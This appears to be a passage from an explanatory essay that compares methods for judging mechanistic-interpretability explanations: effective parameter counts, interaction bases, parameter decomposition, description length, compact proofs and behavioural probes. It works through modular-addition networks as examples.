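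None of these standards covers how the inputs are labeled, so a test for waves can meet them and still depend on the order of the numbers.

### Counting the parameters that matter

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this degeneracy and argue that it hides a network's structure. They measure it with a quantity from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which several parameter settings can give the same function.

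Let the behavioural loss be the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings for which this loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is then

N_eff(ε) = 2λ(ε), where λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

For example, suppose a network has three weights, each measured relative to its trained value, and its behavioural loss is w₁². The loss is below ε whenever w₁ is between −√ε and √ε, whatever the other two weights are. Within a fixed range of weights, V therefore grows in proportion to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and an effective count of 1.

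An invertible linear map of the weights multiplies every volume by the same constant, and taking the derivative of the logarithm removes that constant. The count therefore meets the stricter standard, as long as the region of weights under study is transformed too.

The effective parameter count does depend on the tolerance ε. For example, if the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the w⁴ term dominates when ε is well above 0.0001, and the single weight counts as half a parameter. When ε is well below 0.0001, the w² term dominates and the weight counts as one parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest basing it on the variation between networks trained from different starting points. They use modular addition to explain why some tolerance is needed. Deleting parts of the trained network improves its loss, so a count with no tolerance would include parts that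 play no role in the algorithm.

Degeneracy can arise when activations in a layer are linearly dependent, when the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent, or when ReLU neurons fire on the same inputs. In the last case, the neurons act as a purely linear layer, so their weights can partly be mixed without changing the output.

The last of these probably matters in modular addition. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, neighbouring neurons of the same frequency differ in phase by 0.054 radians on average. By direct calculation, only one of two such neurons fires on about 1.7% of input pairs, and its activity on those pairs is at most about 5% of its peak. The two neurons are nearly interchangeable, so the effective count should be well below the number of weights.

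A low effective count would not settle whether the neurons follow a formula, because it measures how many numbers matter, whether or not they can be derived from one another. Suppose one layer has 44 evenly spaced phases, which a single rule generates, and another has 44 unrelated phases, which an analyst has to list. If the outputs are equally sensitive to each phase, both layers have the same effective count.

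### A basis computed from the network

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose an *interaction basis*, which removes the first two kinds of degeneracy. For each layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Record the layer's activity on many inputs and find its uncorrelated directions.
2. Drop directions in which the activity doesn't vary, and rescale the others to have equal variance.
3. Measure how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the rescaled activity, and rotate the axes so that their effects are uncorrelated.
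4. Drop directions that have no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The method gives the same final axes, apart from changes of sign, after any invertible linear map of the original activity. However, if two directions have exactly the same effect on the output, every rotation of the two is equally good, so the method doesn't determine a unique pair of axes.

Modular addition produces such ties. All positions on the circle are equivalent, so a cosine and a sine of the same frequency should have the same effect. This tie is harmless because it leaves only the starting phase undetermined. But if all five frequencies in an idealised network had equal strength, all ten directions would tie, and a direction that mixes five frequencies would be as good as one that contains a single frequency.

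*The Local Interaction Basis* tests a variant that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. The researchers trained five transformers to add modulo 113 and compared the new basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores what later layers do with the activity. In the middle layer, they found about 14 irrelevant directions with PCA and three with the new basis, across all five networks.

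The new basis was no better at isolating frequencies. The researchers took the ten most important directions in each of three layers and counted those in which one Fourier term explained over 90% of the variance. The totals were 74 of 150 for the new basis and 68 for PCA, but excluding one network changes them to 61 and 63. Near-ties between frequencies could explain some of the directions that mix frequencies.

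The researchers also counted how many connections between directions a network needs to keep 99.9% accuracy. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the neuron layer in only three. An algorithm for grouping connected directions separated the frequencies in some networks, but not reliably.

The method did better on small image classifiers, where 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve accuracy. It also isolated a single direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles. In GPT2-small, a language model, the directions were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis, but this increased the loss by a fairly large amount, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. They concluded that the method in its current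 form doesn't work for large language models.

Even a perfect version of the method would solve only part of the problem, because it chooses directions in a layer, not functions of the input. In the modular-addition test, the researchers used a Fourier transform to label each direction. Without those labels, a direction is a table of 12,769 values. In Nguyen's multiplication network, the method might find the right directions, but an analyst who labelled them with ordinary waves would still see disorder.

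### Splitting the weights into simple parts

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but call it unnecessarily long. They look for a shorter one using attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and the components sum to the original weights.

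Training pushes the components towards two further goals. As few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. To pursue the first goal, the method estimates each component's influence on the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and trains those to reproduce the original output. For the second, it tries to minimise

Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l rank(P_{c,l})

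where P_{c,l} is the part of component c in layer l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on input x and 0 otherwise. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models this way, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. Modular addition was not among the three.

An invertible linear map of the activity does not change ranks. But rank is not smooth enough to train on, so the method penalises a sum of powers of the weights' singular values instead. Stretching the activity changes that sum, so in practice the method depends more on the choice of coordinates than the formula implies.

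The formula can be applied by hand to an idealised addition layer with 512 neurons and five frequencies. The input weights and the output weights each have rank 10, so treating the layer as one component gives a total of 20 for every input. If every neuron is a component, each active neuron adds 2, and about half of them fire on a given pair, for a total of about 512. This higher total counts against treating each neuron as a component. Splitting the layer by frequency gives five components that add 4 each when active. The network uses all five on every pair, so the total is again 20 and the measure gives no reason to separate them.

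The layer works because the output phases are double the input phases, and this rule also cannot be detected from the ranks. If the output phases were random, the output weights would still have rank 10, but the network could no longer add.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and used a much stricter test of which pieces are unneeded. The output has to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, fully or partly, and they search for the combination that changes the output most.

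A fake decomposition shows the need for a harder test, one that leaves some supposedly inactive components in place. For every training input, an analyst invents a component that gives the right output for that input and labels it active only there. One more component makes up the difference from the original weights. The components add up to the original weights and only one is used per input, but the decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. For modular addition, it would have 12,769 components plus the remainder. It fails the harder test because the components left in place would spoil the output.

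The decomposition of the language model only partly passed. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of pieces labelled unneeded, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal. But the researchers are not sure how much robustness to demand, because a long enough search can also exploit faint noise from parts that play almost no role.

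They also concede that they have no principled, general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is. Rank and frequency of use are stand-ins, and the weights used on an input may have a short description even when the computation does not.

### Measuring the length of an explanation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length directly to explanations. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a network's activity to a receiver. The message consists of the active features and their strengths. The receiver also needs the decoder, which turns features back into activity, so the total length includes both the message and the decoder.

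For one layer of GPT-2, a typical autoencoder has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, for a total of about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits, although the autoencoder reproduces them less exactly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. They put the message length at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They apparently multiplied two quantities that the formula adds. The message is longer than the autoencoder's by either figure, and the decoder would be astronomically large.

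Using fewer active features doesn't always make a description shorter. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time. On average one feature is active, and coding the two separately takes 2 bits. Adding a third feature that replaces the other two when both are present lowers the average number of active features to 0.75, but coding the three features separately takes 2.43 bits.

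A similar calculation for modular addition shows that the shortest description depends on the description language. The logits depend mainly on ten numbers per input pair, and the sum almost entirely determines these numbers. At 8 bits each, sending the ten numbers for all 12,769 pairs takes about 1,020,000 bits. Sending the sum for each pair, along with a table of the ten numbers for each of the 113 sums, takes about 96,000. Replacing the table with a formula in cosines saves about another 9,000 bits. If the language has no cosines, the version with the table is the shortest of these options, so an analyst minimising description length would describe the network as a lookup table even though it uses waves.

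Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a more general account. They divide the cost of communicating a network's behaviour into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections it needs:

total length = complexity of the explanation + corrections needed to recover the behaviour

They then look for the least complex explanation whose errors stay within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance applies to every component the explanation covers, so getting the final answers right isn't enough. A person must be able to rebuild each component from its description, so describing one as "a mathematical function" would fail. In the addition network, the polynomials for the 433 neurons could meet this standard, but a rule that only lists the numbers on which a neuron fires strongly might not.

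Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computational abilities. They measure a simpler structure in the network itself instead of asking people to rate explanations, but they must still choose which structures count as simple. For a single network, the invariance theorem may do little to limit the effect of that choice.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

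Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 48, 48 and 48, the 50 receives about 80% of the attention, but if the other three numbers are 49, it receives about 53%.

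Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of running that calculation on a particular network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, since the general argument is short by comparison.

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
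|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only cases with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to avoid checking every set of three | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound related parts separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. An explanation can therefore make a proof much shorter with little loss in the guarantee, but the loss grows where the explanation no longer matches the network closely.

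The last two rows differ only in how the proof handles related quantities. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it guarantees only that the total is at least −10. Combining the terms in y first gives the correct value of 0. A similar rearrangement doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

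Better explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being attended to. The more closely a network fitted this assumption, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. For one type of proof, the fit explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

The main obstacle is noise. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the real error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. A network with a short algorithm may therefore still get a loose guarantee because its errors are hard to track.

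*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations produced by any method. They are well suited to the dispute about heuristics because one analyst can base a proof on waves and another on neuron rules, and the two proofs can be compared by length and by the accuracy they guarantee.

In a simple modular addition layer with 512 neurons, computing the logits for all 12,769 input pairs takes about 740 million multiplications, but the input and output weights contain only about 116,000 numbers. A proof that uses each weight a few times would be thousands of times shorter than checking every pair. Yip and colleagues derive their error bounds from this kind of calculation, but the bounds are loose and don't yet guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. An analyst with a list of unrelated rules would have to show that the rules' errors cancel for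 every sum, which could take as long as running the network on every pair.

The method can still depend on the analyst's basis, because its count leaves out the general argument, where an analyst could hide a custom-made basis. A fair comparison has to count that argument's length too. The evidence so far is also limited to a small network with no layer of ReLU neurons.

### Evidence from behaviour alone

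Accuracy on unseen examples is the simplest behavioural test, and measuring it requires no choice of basis. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, and it answered almost all of the remaining 8,939 correctly. A lookup table of the training answers, with random guesses for all other pairs, would get about 1% of the unseen pairs right. Using the stored answer for 60 + 70 to answer 70 + 60, and likewise for other reversed pairs, would raise this only to about 30%. The network's accuracy therefore rules out a plain lookup table.

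Overlapping heuristics can also pass the test. For example, the rule that favours answers in {0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78, 105} when a and b are both in that set covers 49 pairs, about 15 of which would be in the training data. A network could learn the rule from those pairs and apply it to the rest, and enough rules of this kind could cover every pair.

Withholding all 49 pairs from training would be a harder test. The network would have no examples from which to learn an independent rule for that set. If it used shared waves, it could still learn each number's place on the circle from other pairs. But other rules might still cover some of the missing pairs, and the analyst has to suspect which frequency the network uses before choosing the set.

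The logits contain more information than the answers. An analyst can put them in a table with one row for each pair of inputs and one column for each candidate answer. If the network gave the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0, this table would have rank 113. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the five-cosine formula explains 95% of the variance, and a table built from that formula has rank 10. The best rank-10 approximation must therefore explain at least 95%, and a standard matrix decomposition can find it without using cosines. Renaming the numbers only reorders the rows and columns, so it doesn't change this result.

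The same formula depends only on how far a candidate answer is from the right one. Replacing every logit with the average over all cases at the same distance would therefore explain at least 95% of the variance. Unrelated rules would be unlikely to produce such uniform scores, because their errors would fall on different inputs. This is good evidence for a shared pattern, and an analyst can obtain it by knowing the addition table, without the Fourier basis. It doesn't show how the network produces the pattern, so it can't distinguish between procedures such as Clock and Pizza.

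The planetary-orbit study by Vafa and colleagues used a different behavioural test, called an inductive-bias probe. The researcher proposes a state that the network should be tracking, such as the positions and velocities of the planets, then fine-tunes the network on small new tasks that depend on this state and examines how it generalises to other inputs. A network that organises its inputs by the proposed state should treat inputs with the same state alike.

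For modular addition, the obvious state is the sum. A researcher could assign each of the 113 sums a random label of +1 or −1, fine-tune the network to predict the labels for some of the pairs, and check whether it gives other pairs with the same sum the same label. This would test whether the network can reuse the sum for a new purpose, which ordinary accuracy doesn't show.

The result would depend heavily on the new task. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the readout from the ten directions behind the network's logits. Those directions contain waves of five frequencies, which on average can reproduce only about 9% of the variance in random labels for the sums, so the network would fail badly on such labels. It could pass easily if the labels instead followed a wave of one of its key frequencies. The network and its algorithm are the same in both cases, so failing on random labels would not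 show that it relies on unrelated heuristics.

Fine-tuning more of the network would weaken this objection, but the more the weights change, the less the result reveals about the original network. The choice of state can also mislead, since a model that predicts orbits from the shapes of ellipses may not need to compute forces. A successful probe is therefore better evidence than a failed one, but it shows only that the state is available to the network, not how the network computes it.

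Each test leaves the analyst with at least one choice:

| Test | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameter count | Many weights can change together without changing the outputs | That a formula generates the values that matter | Tolerance and set of inputs |
| Interaction basis | Which directions in a layer affect later layers | What each direction computes, or how to separate equally strong frequencies | Set of inputs and labels for the directions |
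| Parameter decomposition | A few low-rank parts are enough for each input | Rules that link neurons, or divisions between parts that always work together | Measure of simplicity and required robustness |
| Length of an explanation | One explanation is shorter than another at the same accuracy | That no shorter explanation exists | Language and permitted error |
| Compact proofs | An explanation is good enough to guarantee a certain accuracy | That the network has no short algorithm when the guarantee is loose | Which operations and arguments count towards the length |
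| Accuracy on unseen pairs | The network is more than a table of its training answers | That it uses one algorithm instead of overlapping heuristics | Which pairs to withhold |
| Rank and uniformity of the logits | The scores follow a few shared patterns | How the network computes those patterns | How much variance the patterns must explain |
| Inductive-bias probe | The network can reuse a proposed state in new tasks | That the state or a short algorithm is absent when the probe fails | Proposed state, new tasks and method of fine-tuning |
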